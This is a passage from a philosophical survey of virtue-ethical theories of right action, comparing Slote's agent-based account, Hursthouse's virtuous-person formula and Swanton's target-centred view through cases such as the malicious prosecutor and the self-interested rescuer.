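Van Zyl accepts that Slote's explanation of the duty leads to paradox, and offers him a different one. She separates what a person ought to do from whether the person's act is right. People ought to do what a virtuous person would characteristically choose in the circumstances, but whether their act is right depends on their actual motive. She imagines a man who gets a woman pregnant. The woman is deeply in love with him, and he ought to marry her or support her in some other way. If he marries her only to secure a large inheritance, he has done what he ought to do, but van Zyl would not say that he did the right thing. If he protested that he had followed everyone's advice, we could answer that he had followed it only outwardly.

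Van Zyl's proposal removes the contradiction, because the prosecutor's duty no longer changes with his motive. But it does this by allowing an act to be wrong even though the person ought to do it. Critics who say that the prosecutor acts rightly usually mean that he does what he ought to do, and van Zyl agrees that he does. She later went further, arguing that Slote is not describing rightness in the usual sense.

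Her proposal also leaves the source of the duty unclear. She denies that she has mixed two theories, because she treats "do what a virtuous person would do" only as practical advice. Copying benevolent people is the most reliable way for someone to express benevolence. But a prosecutor who feels only malice has no benevolence or public spirit to express, so this cannot be why he ought to prosecute. If he ought to prosecute anyway, the choices of virtuous people must matter for some other reason, which Slote's account does not supply.

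### People who have no better motive

Das's rescuer is a harder case for Slote, because he has no official duties that might explain why he should act. He dives in only to impress the child's mother, so the rescue is wrong by Slote's test. Staying where he was would also be wrong, because it would show indifference to the child. Fink argues that if people ought to resist acting from bad motives, and this man's only motive for the rescue is a bad one, then he ought to resist it and the child will drown.

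Copp and Sobel describe a rescuer who acts from malice towards the person who threw the victim into the water. They say he still ought to save her, because otherwise her life will be wasted, and that this is also why a good person would want him to save her. They compare virtue to a telescope, which helps people find what already matters in the world. They think Slote treats virtue more like a searchlight, without which the world would have no moral features.

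These cases also bring back the principle that "ought" implies "can", which Ross used to argue that nobody has a duty to act from a motive they lack. Slote avoids part of that argument, because on his view a person with no good motive can still act permissibly from a neutral one. But Hurka, and Daniel Jacobson in "An Unsolved Problem for Slote's Agent-Based Virtue Ethics" (2002), point out that some people can do their duty only from a vicious motive, and also act wrongly if they fail to do it. They ought to avoid acting wrongly but cannot, because whatever they do is wrong. Jacobson thinks many psychologically realistic choices are like this.

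Slote replies that a malevolent man who sees someone he can hurt may still be able to refrain. His restraint would not express his malevolence, so it would not be wrong. Slote relies here on compatibilism, the view that people can be free to act otherwise even if earlier causes determine what they do.

Doviak uses the example of a wicked man to argue that refraining does not always help. The man enjoys inflicting pain and cannot bring himself to act out of concern for others. If he leaves an innocent person alone, he will do so only because he fears prison, a motive Doviak calls a "pathetic form of self-concern". The example depends on this fear being a bad motive. If it is no worse than the debtor's fear of a lawsuit, the man can avoid wrongdoing by leaving his victim alone, as Slote says. Jacobson's objection is more secure where the duty is to *do* something. The prosecutor cannot avoid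 wrongdoing by dropping the case, because that would show how little he cares about his job. The rescuer cannot avoid it by refraining either, because that would mean watching a child drown.

Slote's reply also conflicts with another part of his theory. He judges an act by the agent's total motivation, not the single desire that prompted it, because someone can act from love for one person while neglecting everyone else. Copp and Sobel test this idea on two characters from Philip Pullman's novel *The Amber Spyglass*. Marisa Coulter is cruel and corrupt but gives her life to save her daughter Lyra. Her total motivation is vicious, so Slote has to say the sacrifice was wrong. Lyra's character is admirable overall, so he has to say she does nothing wrong even when she lies for fun. A malevolent man who holds back from hurting someone is still malevolent overall, so his restraint would be wrong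 after all.

Copp and Sobel suggest that Slote judge an act only by the parts of the agent's motivation that helped cause it. Coulter then acts rightly, because she acts out of love, and Lyra's lies are wrong. Slote can also say again that a malevolent man does no wrong by holding back. But the change doesn't solve the problem of Das's rescuer, because his bad motive causes the rescue.

### Thinking about one's own motives

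Cox's objection starts from the proposal that if an act is right, there must be a way for the agent to reason towards it that is both accurate and morally permissible. Reasoning is accurate, in his sense, if it picks out the features that make the act right, which on Slote's account are features of the agent's own motives. But a woman who cares about a sick friend thinks about what the friend needs. If she instead worked out which choice would best express her caring nature, she would be guilty of what Cox calls "moral narcissism". The accurate reasoning would then be wrong by Slote's own standard.

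Cox illustrates the problem with the Hazzards, an imaginary couple in 17th-century New England. After many prayers, repeated dreams about an angel and long talks with their spiritual advisor, they come to believe that they can save their son Jack's soul only by killing him. They kill him out of care, so an agent-based theorist may have to accept that they act rightly. Cox expects some theorists to accept this, and so looks at how the parents reason. They ask what would be best for Jack. This is a caring question, but to reason accurately about whether the killing is right on an agent-based account, they would have to ask what would best express their care for him. Parents who considered only that question would be thinking about themselves rather than their son.

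Slote gives a partial answer. He says that good people follow a good heart and not a theory, and that those who do examine their motives find their attention "doubles back" on the world. In his example, a woman deciding whether to allow heroic surgery for her gravely ill mother cannot work out what would express her care without thinking about her mother's situation. Cox grants that Slote does not want people to reason about their motives all the time, but argues that they should at least be *allowed* to reason from what makes their acts right.

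A defender of Slote could reject that demand by borrowing Crisp's reply to Ross's regress, which is that a full account of duty need not match the agent's own thoughts. Cox objects that conscientious people would then have to set aside their understanding of rightness just when they needed it most, and that others could blame them on grounds they had been obliged to ignore. Some consequentialists avoid this problem by defining right acts through rules that people can follow openly, but Cox sees no similar solution for an agent-based theory. Ransome, in *Is Agent-Based Virtue Ethics Self-Undermining?*, reaches a similar conclusion about Slote's reliance on benevolence and suggests that the theory may have to stop being agent-based to solve the problem.

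### Weighing virtue against vice

Several philosophers have tried to keep Slote's starting point but change his test. Slote doesn't compare an act with its alternatives, so on his test an act from a bad motive is wrong even if everything else the agent could do is worse. Doviak compares all the acts open to the agent. He scores each virtue an act would express between 0 and 1, and each vice between 0 and −1, based on the agent's beliefs, intentions and emotions as well as motives. The act with the highest total score is right. If every total is negative, the agent ought to do whatever is least vicious, so there is always something right to do.

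The numbers below are an illustration, not Doviak's own. They describe Das's rescuer.

| What the man does | Virtue | Vice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the child drown | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Saves the child to seduce the mother | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Saves the child out of self-righteousness | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

If only the first two acts are open to him, he ought to save the child, which is the verdict Slote could not reach. Saving the child scores −0.5, which is higher than the other act's −1.2. The other act combines two vices, callousness towards the child and the wish to manipulate the mother.

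The third row comes from an objection in *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)*. Self-righteousness is unattractive, but it is closer to virtue than sexual manipulation. If the man could have saved the child out of self-righteousness, saving the child to seduce the mother becomes wrong. Doviak might answer, with Ross, that people cannot choose which of their motives to act from, so the second and third rows are not separate options. But his theory would then depend on a claim Ross gave little argument for.

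The scores also create a problem in the example of the prosecutor. Doviak says that he ought to prosecute, because dropping the case would show indifference to the public and disrespect for his office. Suppose these vices score −0.5 and −0.4, for a total of −0.9. If the prosecutor's malice scores −0.6, he ought to prosecute. If he hates the defendant so much that it scores −1, and nothing else moves him, he ought to let a guilty man go. Doviak assumes that by prosecuting he would also express some respect for his office, which could raise the score enough to make prosecuting right again. But a man who acts from malice alone has no such respect to express, and it is hard to believe that he would stop having a duty to prosecute because he hated the defendant more.

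*Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches* also describes Larry, who loves stealing and whose only options are to steal out of envy or out of boredom. Boredom is the less vicious motive, so Doviak has to say that Larry ought to steal out of boredom. The example assumes that Larry cannot leave other people's property alone, so anyone who accepts that "ought" implies "can" must admit that he has no duty to do so. Doviak's position is still worse than theirs, because he must also say that Larry has a duty to steal.

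Doviak does better with mixed motives. His example is a philanthropist who pays for a hospital both to help her city and to improve her reputation, though either motive alone would have been enough. By Slote's test, the gift seems right because of the first motive and wrong because of the second. Doviak's method gives the gift a single total, and *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* accepts that this solves the problem.

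### Motives that an act fulfils

The same article examines J. P. Walsh's (2016) proposal that an act is right if it *realizes* a praiseworthy motive, meaning that it brings about what the agent wanted. Someone can realize a motive without carrying out the intention that goes with it. For example, a man who intends to go to the gym three times a week to lose weight may go only twice and still lose weight.

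When Das's rescuer saves the child, he expresses his desire to sleep with the mother but does not yet realize (fulfill) it. He would realize it only by sleeping with her, which is the act Walsh calls wrong. To show that the rescue is *right*, Walsh still needs a good motive that the rescue realizes, so he suggests that the man also wants to spare the mother pain. *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches* objects that the man may have no such wish and may simply see the rescue as the best way to get what he wants. Das's description of the man as interested only in impressing the mother supports the objection.

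The prosecutor is a bigger problem for Walsh. He wants his enemy punished, and if he wins the case, he gets what he wants. He then realizes his malice as well as expressing it, so Walsh's distinction does not clear him of acting wrongly.

### Intentions instead of motives

Fink agrees with Ross that people cannot choose their motives, but thinks they can choose their intentions. He therefore proposes that an act is right if the situation calls for a certain virtue and the agent acts with the intention that people with that virtue have. A doctor who withdraws life support to spare a dying patient needless suffering acts compassionately. A doctor who does it to save the hospital money acts callously and, in Fink's view, wrongly, even though the desire to save money is not bad.

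Das's rescuer still acts wrongly on this view, because Fink judges him by his ultimate intention. The rescuer intends to get the child out of the water, but only as a means to seducing the mother. Fink grants at first that the man seems to do the right thing, but concludes that he does "the wrong thing for the wrong reason". He would presumably say the same about the malicious prosecutor, since he says that a teacher who fails a student to make her suffer acts wrongly, even though the teacher has every justification for failing her. If Fink considered only the immediate intention, to save the child, he could approve of the rescue, but he could not distinguish between the two doctors, who both immediately intend to withdraw life support.

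Fink's view does offer an answer to the problem about "ought" and "can". In his view, the man ought to save the child for the child's own sake, and he can do so without caring about the child because he can choose that intention. This requires that people can make choices without any motive. Fink admits that his account presupposes this idea, which he associates with the existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre. Many philosophers hold instead that being caused by a desire makes something an action, which rules out unmotivated choices. Ross also thought that people always act from some motive.

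Fink's example of a nurse raises a further difficulty. He says that a nurse who tries to meet her patients' needs acts benevolently even if her motive is to earn a living. But when he discusses the rescuer, he is willing to agree with Steven Sverdlik that people's ultimate intentions have the same content as their motives. If that is true of the nurse, her ultimate intention is to earn a living and her patients' welfare is a means to it, so she would be acting wrongly for the same reason as the rescuer. To approve of the nurse, Fink has to say that she can take her patients' welfare as an end while working for the money. He would then have to explain why the rescuer could not take the child's welfare as an end in the same way.

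### Slote's turn to empathy

Slote has since revised his account to base it on empathy. Cox describes a version from 2003 in which empathic caring is the standard for virtue and matters morally because people naturally admire or approve of it. Fink thinks that further changes in *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007) and *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010) may allow Slote to avoid the conflict with "ought implies can".

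The rescuer remains a difficult case for any account based on empathy. If the agent's own empathy decides whether the act is right, the rescuer acts wrongly because he feels nothing for the child. If it is enough that an empathic person would save the child, the rescue is right, but the rescuer's actual motive doesn't affect whether it is right.

Das, who criticized Slote's revised account in 2015, argued in 2017 that all virtue-ethical accounts of right action face a dilemma of this kind. He thinks they are plausible only to the extent that they stop being distinctively virtue-ethical. He blames their emphasis on motives and traits, which nobody controls at the moment of acting, and their neglect of the will. Fink replies that good intentions belong to virtue as much as good motives do, so a theory can account for the will and still ground rightness in the agent. But to keep his own theory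 agent-based, Fink has to say that the man who saves the child acts wrongly.

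## The view that a right act is what a virtuous person would do

Slote judges an act by the motive of the person who does it. Rosalind Hursthouse compares the act with what a virtuous person would do in the same situation. Her verdict on the malicious prosecutor therefore depends on whether she compares only what people do or also why they do it.

### The formula and its revisions

Hursthouse (1991), in *Virtue Theory and Abortion*, gives her theory the same structure as its rivals. A deontologist might begin by claiming that an act is right if it accords with a moral rule, and then has to explain what a moral rule is. A utilitarian begins by claiming that an act is right if it has the best consequences, and then has to explain which consequences are best. Hursthouse begins by claiming that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would do it in the circumstances. She then explains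 that a virtuous person has and exercises the virtues, and that a virtue is a character trait human beings need to flourish, or live well.

She denies that this is trivially circular, because she defines the virtues as dispositions to feel and react in certain ways, as well as to act rightly, and holds that their connection with flourishing makes them virtues. Slote suspects that an account of flourishing would itself have to mention right action, and she leaves that question open.

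Hursthouse revised the formula twice:

- In 1996 she changed "would do" to "would characteristically do", meaning what a virtuous person would do when acting in character.
- In 1999 she added an exception for tragic dilemmas. A virtuous person can make the right decision in a tragic dilemma, but the act itself may be "too terrible" to count as right or good.

Kawall (2014), in *Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action*, explains that Hursthouse's word "characteristically" excludes what virtuous people do out of character, for instance when exhausted or drugged. Swanton thinks Hursthouse needed the word because Hursthouse wants real people to set the standard, and even good people have lapses. Kawall's example of a tragic dilemma is a mother who must either choose one of her children to live or let all of them die.

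A virtuous prosecutor who acts "characteristically" prosecutes out of a concern for justice. But the word leaves open whether another prosecutor must share that motive to act rightly.

The formula does not always pick out a single act either. In Hursthouse's example, two virtuous women in the same circumstances each have a father on life support. One has the machine turned off and the other leaves it on, and both act rightly. Swanton quotes a similar formula from Zagzebski that allows for such cases. It defines a right act as one that a virtuously motivated person with a good understanding of the situation *might* do, and a duty as what such a person *would* do. So if some virtuous people would join the charity drive and others would not, the neighbour can stay out of it without failing in a duty.

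Swanton doubts that virtuous people always know enough to set the standard for right action. A kind and just person may know nothing about medicine, so for medical questions Hursthouse would have to require medical knowledge as well as virtue. Sometimes nobody has the knowledge. Swanton imagines wise and benevolent officials who restrict genetically modified food because its dangers are still unknown. If the food is in fact safe, they have kept cheaper and more plentiful food from people who needed it. They act rightly by Hursthouse's formula, although they fail to achieve what a benevolent person wants. Hurka's well-meaning prosecutor, who convicts an innocent man on good evidence, raises the same problem. But neither example helps us decide what to say about people with bad motives.

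### Whether the motive is part of what a virtuous person would do

Van Zyl tests the formula on Joe, a doctor who is eating in a restaurant when a man at a nearby table begins to choke on a chicken bone. Joe is irritated and goes on eating his steak. Then he realizes that a death would spoil his meal and that a rescue would impress everyone in the room. He walks over, announces that he is a doctor and dislodges the bone. A virtuous doctor would have done what Joe did if we describe it as "helping a choking man", but not if we describe it as "saving a life to show off".

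There are therefore two ways to read Hursthouse's formula. On the *conduct reading*, people act rightly if they do the same thing that a virtuous person would do. On the *motive reading*, they must also do it for the same sort of reason. The two readings give different answers in most of the report's cases:

| Case | Conduct reading | Motive reading |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor brings the case out of malice | Right | Not right |
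| The debtor pays because he fears a lawsuit | Right | Not right |
| The man saves the child to impress the mother | Right | Not right |
| The neighbour declines out of indifference | Right if a virtuous person might also decline | Not right |

The neighbour's case is less certain because much depends on what counts as his circumstances. A virtuous person with a sick parent at home might well decline, but the neighbour has no such reason. The formula concerns what a virtuous person would do in his position, with a free evening and nothing better to do than enjoy some trivial pleasure. If such a person would always join, the refusal is not right on either reading, and Trianosky is mistaken to call it permissible.

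Hursthouse has given some support to both readings. In a later chapter of *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), she says that acting virtuously means acting for the right reasons. Van Zyl notes that this excludes people who help others, face danger or tell the truth for an ulterior reason or under compulsion, and concludes that Hursthouse favours the motive reading. That passage alone doesn't prove that she does, because acting virtuously could mean what Aristotle meant by action from virtue, which requires more than doing the right thing. But Kawall cites a 2006 article in which Hursthouse addresses the question directly. She says that a badly motivated person can act rightly in a loose sense, but that in the central cases a right act also needs the right motive and reason.

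The case for the motive reading rests on what van Zyl calls the problem of *accidental rightness*. Joe helped the man on purpose, but he did it to impress the other diners, not because the man needed help. It was only luck that the act that would impress them was also the one he ought to do. If calling an act right means praising the person who did it, Joe's act should not be called right, because nobody deserves praise for good luck.

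Van Zyl rejects this argument as an objection to Ross and other deontologists, because they don't use "right" as a term of praise. She agrees with Michael Stocker that someone who keeps a promise, but not from a sense of duty, has still done all he promised to do, even if he does what duty requires only by luck. She thinks the two sides are mostly talking about different things, since deontologists want to know what makes an act obligatory or permissible, while Hursthouse wants to know what makes an act good. Hursthouse dislikes the term "right action" because it suggests that any act that is not right must be wrong. She says she uses it only "under pressure", to keep up a conversation with philosophers who find it natural.

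The debtor's case shows why the motive reading needs this explanation. He pays because he fears a lawsuit, whereas a virtuous person would pay because he owes the money, so on the motive reading the debtor's payment is not right. If "not right" meant "wrong", he would do wrong whether or not he paid. Even Slote avoids this result, because he allows people to act permissibly from motives that are neither good nor bad. The motive reading is much more plausible as an account of which acts deserve admiration. But then it doesn't settle whether the prosecutor or the rescuer does anything *wrong*, and Hursthouse needs the conduct reading or a separate account of wrongness to settle that.

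### Exercising a moral right viciously

Hursthouse comes closer to an account of wrongness in the second half of her 1991 article, where she applies her theory to abortion. She sets aside what the law should be and supposes, for the sake of argument, that women have a moral right to end a pregnancy. She thinks nothing follows about the morality of abortion, because people can exercise a moral right cruelly, callously or selfishly and so "act viciously". Love and friendship do not last, she says, if people constantly insist on their rights. She allows that if justice is very closely tied to rights, a woman who exercises her right may at least not be acting *unjustly*.

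Hursthouse asks whether a woman who has an abortion in particular circumstances acts virtuously, viciously or neither. The answer depends largely on the woman's reasons and attitudes. Hursthouse sees no vice in a woman who seeks an abortion because childbearing has worn her out, because she works in a mine and has to haul coal along tunnels, or because she fears that another child would make her a worse parent to the children she has. But she considers it callous and light-minded to treat an abortion as no more serious than a haircut. She expects readers to dispute some of these judgments, and says she aims to show which concepts the discussion needs, not to settle it.

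Hursthouse says that people can exercise their rights viciously, but does not add that they act wrongly. Elsewhere in the article, however, she says that every vice yields a prohibition, such as "do not act cruelly". She also describes the right decision as one that "does not itself fall under a vice-related term", so a cruel or callous decision is not the right one. She is more direct in *Reproduction and ethics*, her 1998 entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where she says that it may be "morally quite wrong" for people to exercise a right they certainly have, particularly within families.

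These passages make it likely that Hursthouse counts at least some vicious exercises of a right as wrong. On that view, Trianosky's creditor, who coldly insists on repayment from someone who needs the money more, may be acting wrongly even though he has a right to the money. But Hursthouse may disagree with Trianosky less than it seems, because she says in the same entry that people can act well or badly within families when no question of rights or even duties arises. If she would call an act wrong when it breaches no duty, she could agree with Trianosky that the creditor has no obligation to forgive the debt.

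Hursthouse does not say what to think when a virtuous person would have done the same thing for a better reason. Her entry says there is "all the difference in the world", morally, between having doctors take one's mother off life support for her sake and doing it to avoid the medical bills. If a good son would also have told the doctors to stop, for his mother's sake, then on the conduct reading the son who wants to save money acts rightly. But Hursthouse would call his decision callous, and by the description in her 1991 article a callous decision cannot be right. Her texts also leave open whether the malicious prosecutor acts rightly. A virtuous prosecutor would bring the same case, but "do not act maliciously" is as much a rule of her theory as "do not act cruelly".

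Hursthouse clearly separates a right decision from a character flaw in one kind of case. A woman may be right to have an abortion but have become pregnant because she was irresponsible or irresolute. Her decision is not itself irresponsible, but it reflects a moral failing, because without the failing she would not have had to make it. Hursthouse thinks guilt can then be appropriate, and she applies much the same reasoning to men. This does not help with the prosecutor, whose flaw is his reason for acting now rather than something he did earlier.

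### People who have faults to correct

The malicious prosecutor is a vicious man who does what a virtuous person would do. Robert Johnson's "Virtue and Right" (2003) concerns the opposite case, in which a flawed person rightly does something that a virtuous person would not do. McAleer's *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics* (2010) describes Johnson's main example, in which a habitual liar who wants to become more honest keeps a list of her lies and reflects on it. A completely honest person would have no lies to write down. McAleer adds that a temperate person can safely walk down a supermarket's ice cream aisle, but that he should avoid it himself. Keeping the list and avoiding the aisle both seem right, but Hursthouse's formula does not count them as right, because no virtuous person would need to do them.

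Nieswandt and Hlobil (2018), in *Virtues for the Imperfect*, put the objection as a short argument:

1. Some acts are right for people with faults, although a fully virtuous person would never do them.
2. If Hursthouse's formula is true, a fully virtuous person would do any right act in some circumstances.
3. So the formula is false.

McAleer instead takes Johnson's objection to show that the formula is incomplete, because it cannot explain why people have a duty to improve themselves. He compares it to a system of logic that fails to prove some truths, as opposed to one that proves something false. He finds a similar gap in Aristotle, who denies that shame is a virtue. A person who has done something disgraceful ought to feel ashamed, but a virtuous person never has anything to be ashamed of.

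People with faults can also get bad advice from the formula. Nieswandt and Hlobil mention Gary Watson's example of an irascible squash player who has just lost a match. A virtuous loser would shake hands with his opponent, but this player should not, because he couldn't control his anger. In other cases the formula gives no advice. Someone who has rashly made two conflicting promises should break the less important one, but a virtuous person would have taken care not to make both.

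Hursthouse anticipated the last problem in a 1991 note, where she said that if no virtuous person could have got into a situation, there may be no right act in it. This is plausible when every option is terrible, but much less so for the liar, who harms nobody by keeping her list and seems to deserve some credit for it.

### Separating advice from approval

Van Zyl (2010), in *Right action and the non-virtuous agent*, defends Hursthouse by distinguishing between assessing an act and deciding what to do. She uses the formula only for assessment. For advice, she turns to Hursthouse's virtue and vice rules, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is cruel", which people can follow without imagining a perfect person in their place. Hursthouse mocks the idea that a pregnant fifteen-year-old would have to ask whether Socrates would have an abortion in her circumstances. The liar can learn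 from the rules that she ought to work on her honesty, even if her list does not earn what Hursthouse calls a "tick of approval".

Nieswandt and Hlobil object that the liar's effort does deserve approval, so the formula still gives the wrong assessment. They also think the rules are circular. Aristotle says the virtuous thing to do is what a person with practical wisdom would choose. If no wise person could be in the liar's position, we cannot use this test to find out what would be honest or cowardly there. But Hursthouse does not need the test, because she thinks people can apply words such as "cruel" and "dishonest" directly. Most people do seem to understand these words without a theory of wisdom.

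The prosecutor is a harder case for van Zyl's proposal. "Do what is just" requires him to prosecute a guilty man. "Do not act maliciously" seems to forbid prosecuting out of malice, so if malice is his only motive, he cannot obey both rules. Van Zyl could say that the rules concern only what people do, not why. The prosecutor would then know that he ought to bring the case. But many vice words, including "malicious" and "vindictive", are mainly about motives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "vindictive" and "calculating" among those that give useful guidance.

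Kawall recommends that virtue ethicists stop using "right" both for acts that deserve praise and for acts that are obligatory or permissible. He adapts a case by Bernard Williams in which a captain will shoot twenty captives unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. In Kawall's version, Jim provoked the captain through his own foolishness. It may be Jim's duty to kill one person to save the others, but nobody would call this admirable. Hursthouse says that such an act is not good enough to be right, but she also says that all obligatory acts are right. Kawall would call praiseworthy acts "morally excellent", keep "right" for obligatory or permissible acts, and give a separate account of each.

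On Kawall's terms, the prosecutor's, the debtor's and the rescuer's acts can all be right without being excellent. This fits most people's judgments of the cases. But Kawall's distinction is not enough to identify which acts are permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that virtue ethicists could explain the best acts through virtue and other kinds of right act through something else, such as legitimate expectations. Anyone who did this would no longer claim that virtue and vice ground all facts about right and wrong.

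Other philosophers have tried to answer Johnson without dividing the notion of rightness. Valerie Tiberius proposes that an act is right if it accords with the *reasons* that would guide a virtuous person. Virtuous people care about maintaining their characters, and the liar can act for the same reason when she writes her list. McAleer replies that acquiring a virtue is not the same as maintaining one. He also worries that if we describe reasons this broadly, very different acts will share them. In the television series *Dexter*, for example, a serial killer murders criminals who have escaped punishment and his step-sister works as a police detective, but both want justice and a safer city.

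McAleer offers several solutions of his own. One begins with what a *vicious* person would do. Another keeps Hursthouse's formula and accepts that the liar's list is not right. McAleer calls such acts *countererogatory*, meaning wrong but good to do. His example is Winston, who cuts down from two packs of cigarettes a day to half a pack. McAleer thinks Winston should not smoke at all, so each cigarette is wrong, but his progress still deserves praise. Winston's case is not very close to the liar's, because his remaining cigarettes are instances of the habit he is trying to break, whereas writing down a lie is not another lie. It is hard to see what would be wrong with keeping the list, except that it is not right by Hursthouse's formula.

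### Dispositions that virtuous people never use

Nieswandt and Hlobil keep the virtuous person as the standard but change the question. Johnson asks what a fully virtuous person who was also a habitual liar would do, but nobody can be both. Nieswandt and Hlobil start with someone who is fully virtuous now and ask what she would do if she lost her honesty. They think she would try to get it back, perhaps by keeping a list of her lies. Keeping the list is then right for the liar, although no virtuous person will keep one while she remains virtuous.

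This requires virtuous people to have dispositions that they never use. Nieswandt and Hlobil compare these to the immune system. A perfectly healthy person can make antibodies against an infection, but someone with an infection is no longer perfectly healthy. We still count the ability as part of being healthy, and would consider a person without it less healthy. In the same way, they argue, a person who would do nothing to recover a lost virtue has a worse character than one who would. They add that virtuous people must be able to fail. Socrates' friends tempted him to escape from prison before his execution, and we could hardly admire him for refusing if he had been unable to give in.

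They base this on a broader account of right action, on which an act is right for someone if that person could arrive at it by good practical reasoning from the attitudes they already have. Reasoning is good if a human society can flourish only when people are disposed to reason that way. In one of their examples, someone sees that a woman needs help and that helping her would be little trouble, so they decide to help.

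Their account allows for right acts with bad motives, because it requires only that the person *could* have done the act for good reasons. The prosecutor believes that the defendant is guilty and that it is his job to prosecute. He could have made the same decision because of those beliefs, so he acts rightly even if he was actually thinking about how much he hates the man. The debtor also acts rightly, because he knows that he owes the money and could have repaid it for that reason.

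The rescuer's case is less straightforward. He acts rightly if knowing that the child is drowning and that he can save it is enough for good reasoning. But Nieswandt and Hlobil do not take a position on whether practical reasoning must also start from a desire. If it must, a man who does not care about the child at all may be unable to reason well to the conclusion that he should save it, and the rescue may not be right. They would then face much the same difficulty as Slote. The neighbour's case depends on whether a flourishing society needs people who sometimes put a trivial pleasure ahead of a good cause. It might, since people who never did so would have exhausting lives, but that would not justify indifference to everyone in need.

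Johnson argued that a virtue of self-improvement would lead to a regress. Anyone who lacked it ought to acquire it, which would take a further virtue, and so on. Nieswandt and Hlobil reply that the regress can stop. At some point a person may be so badly flawed that even a virtuous person has no disposition for dealing with the situation, and then there may be no right act.

They illustrate this with someone whose upbringing has left them with sexist beliefs they cannot shake off. This person has to hire a carer for their sick mother. The best applicant is a man, but the employer wrongly believes that men are likely to be cold and aggressive. Hiring him would wrong the mother, because the employer thinks he is unsuitable, but rejecting him because he is a man would wrong him. A person without the prejudice would hire him, and the mother would get the best carer. So Nieswandt and Hlobil think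 a prejudice can prevent an otherwise sensible act from being right, although they do not think the prosecutor's malice makes his act wrong. The prosecutor could reach the same decision without relying on his malice, but the employer cannot reason well about whom to hire while believing that the best applicant would mistreat their mother.

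## The view that a right act achieves what a virtue aims at

To use Hursthouse's formula, we have to work out what a virtuous person would do in the agent's place. Christine Swanton instead asks whether the act achieves what a virtue aims at. A rescue, for example, achieves the aim of benevolence when the drowning person gets safely out of the water. Swanton set out this target-centred account in her 2001 article and developed it in two books, *Virtue Ethics: A Pluralistic View* (2003) and *Target Centred Virtue Ethics* (2021).

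Swanton addresses readers who agree with Ross that a right act is not the same as a morally good one. She wants virtue ethicists to be able to say, as consequentialists can, that someone did the right thing but deserves no praise, or did the wrong thing but deserves no blame. She offers a test of whether an act succeeds, not a method for making decisions, so an act can pass even if the person who did it never thought about virtue.

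### Fields, responses and targets

Every virtue has a *field*, the things it is concerned with. Courage is concerned with dangerous situations, temperance with bodily pleasures, and other virtues with people, money, art or nature. Swanton defines a virtue as a disposition to respond to the things in its field in an excellent or good enough way. She adds "good enough" because people may count as virtuous without being perfect, especially in a world full of evil and need.

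Swanton calls the different ways of responding well *modes* of moral response. Consequentialists concentrate on promoting what is good, but she thinks people also respond well by respecting, appreciating, loving and creating things. A just person mainly honours the rules of justice and respects other people's status. An art lover appreciates paintings and need not give money to museums. A good friend promotes her friend's good, but also appreciates, respects and even loves her friend.

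The *target* of a virtue is the kind of success that it aims at in a given context. Swanton uses it to define three kinds of act:

- An act is *virtuous in a certain respect*, such as just or kind, if and only if it hits the target of that virtue.
- An act is *from virtue* if it shows all or enough of the excellences that make up the virtue, to a sufficient degree.
- An act is *right* if and only if it is *overall virtuous*, considering all the virtues and vices that bear on it.

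Many virtues have targets outside the agent. A beneficent act promotes someone's welfare, and an efficient act achieves something worthwhile quickly and with few resources. But the target of determination is to try hard over a long time, which a person can do while failing at nearly everything. Courage may have two targets, controlling fear and dealing successfully with danger. Modesty aims only to avoid certain behaviour, such as boasting or talking too much about oneself.

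### Right acts without virtue, and virtue without right acts

Aristotle held that people who are not yet just can do just acts. Swanton explains that these acts hit the target of justice without coming from a just character. Her clearest example is obedience. A person with this virtue obeys legitimate authority without deeply resenting everyone who holds it, but the target of obedience is only to comply with legitimate rules and instructions. An employee who hates all his superiors can therefore do an obedient act, and if nothing else counts against it, the act is right despite his resentment.

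The reverse can also happen. Swanton imagines a policy-maker who cares about the environment and has all the practical wisdom one could ask for. Her policies still turn out to be environmentally disastrous, because no human knew enough to prevent it. Swanton thinks the policies cannot be right, despite her good intentions. Anyone who judges acts by the evidence available at the time would disagree, as they would about Hurka's well-meaning prosecutor. Swanton finds a precedent for her view in Aristotle's virtue of magnificence, which concerns spending large sums well. Aristotle says that the result must be worthy of the expense, and even a wise spender cannot predict every result.

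Swanton thus accepts that luck can affect whether an act is right, which Slote wanted to avoid. She can accept this because she doesn't treat "right" as a word of praise. Van Zyl left open how Swanton would deal with Joe, the doctor who saves a choking man to impress the other diners. Swanton's definitions suggest that Joe's act can be right because it hits the target of beneficence, but that he deserves no praise for it.

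### When motives count

For some targets, motives don't matter. Swanton recalls that Paul Keating, while prime minister of Australia, ushered the Queen to her place with his arm around her waist. Many people thought this was wrong because it was disrespectful. He may only have been following informal Australian manners, or he may have been trying to undermine the monarchy, but these critics condemned the act either way.

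The targets of other virtues include the agent's state of mind. Swanton says we may call an act wrong because it is racist, even if the agent respects the other person's rights and never reveals the racist motive. She agrees with Steven Sverdlik that a motive can sometimes turn a right act into a wrong one, although *Motive and right action* (van Zyl, 2010) argues that such cases have other explanations. *Target-centred virtue ethics* (Brunozzi and Brys, 2023) quotes a passage from Swanton's 2021 book about someone who greatly benefits another person for selfish or manipulative reasons. The act is beneficent, but Swanton thinks it would be odd to call it caring. A just act, however, sometimes needs no particular motive.

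Swanton uses inner targets to object to Hursthouse. A person might do what a virtuous person would do, but without the care a virtuous person would feel. On the conduct reading of Hursthouse's formula, this act is right. Swanton thinks it may only *mimic* a virtuous person's act and may be wrong because it is uncaring or racist. The motive reading avoids this result, but she thinks it is too demanding, because it requires a right act to be done from virtue. She wants motives to count only when they are part of the target of a relevant virtue.

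To apply this test, we need to know when a target includes a motive, and Swanton thinks this often depends on context. A large gift to people in great need may be generous even if the donor gives it with bad grace. In a more personal setting, where the recipients notice the donor's hostility, we may deny that the same gift is generous.

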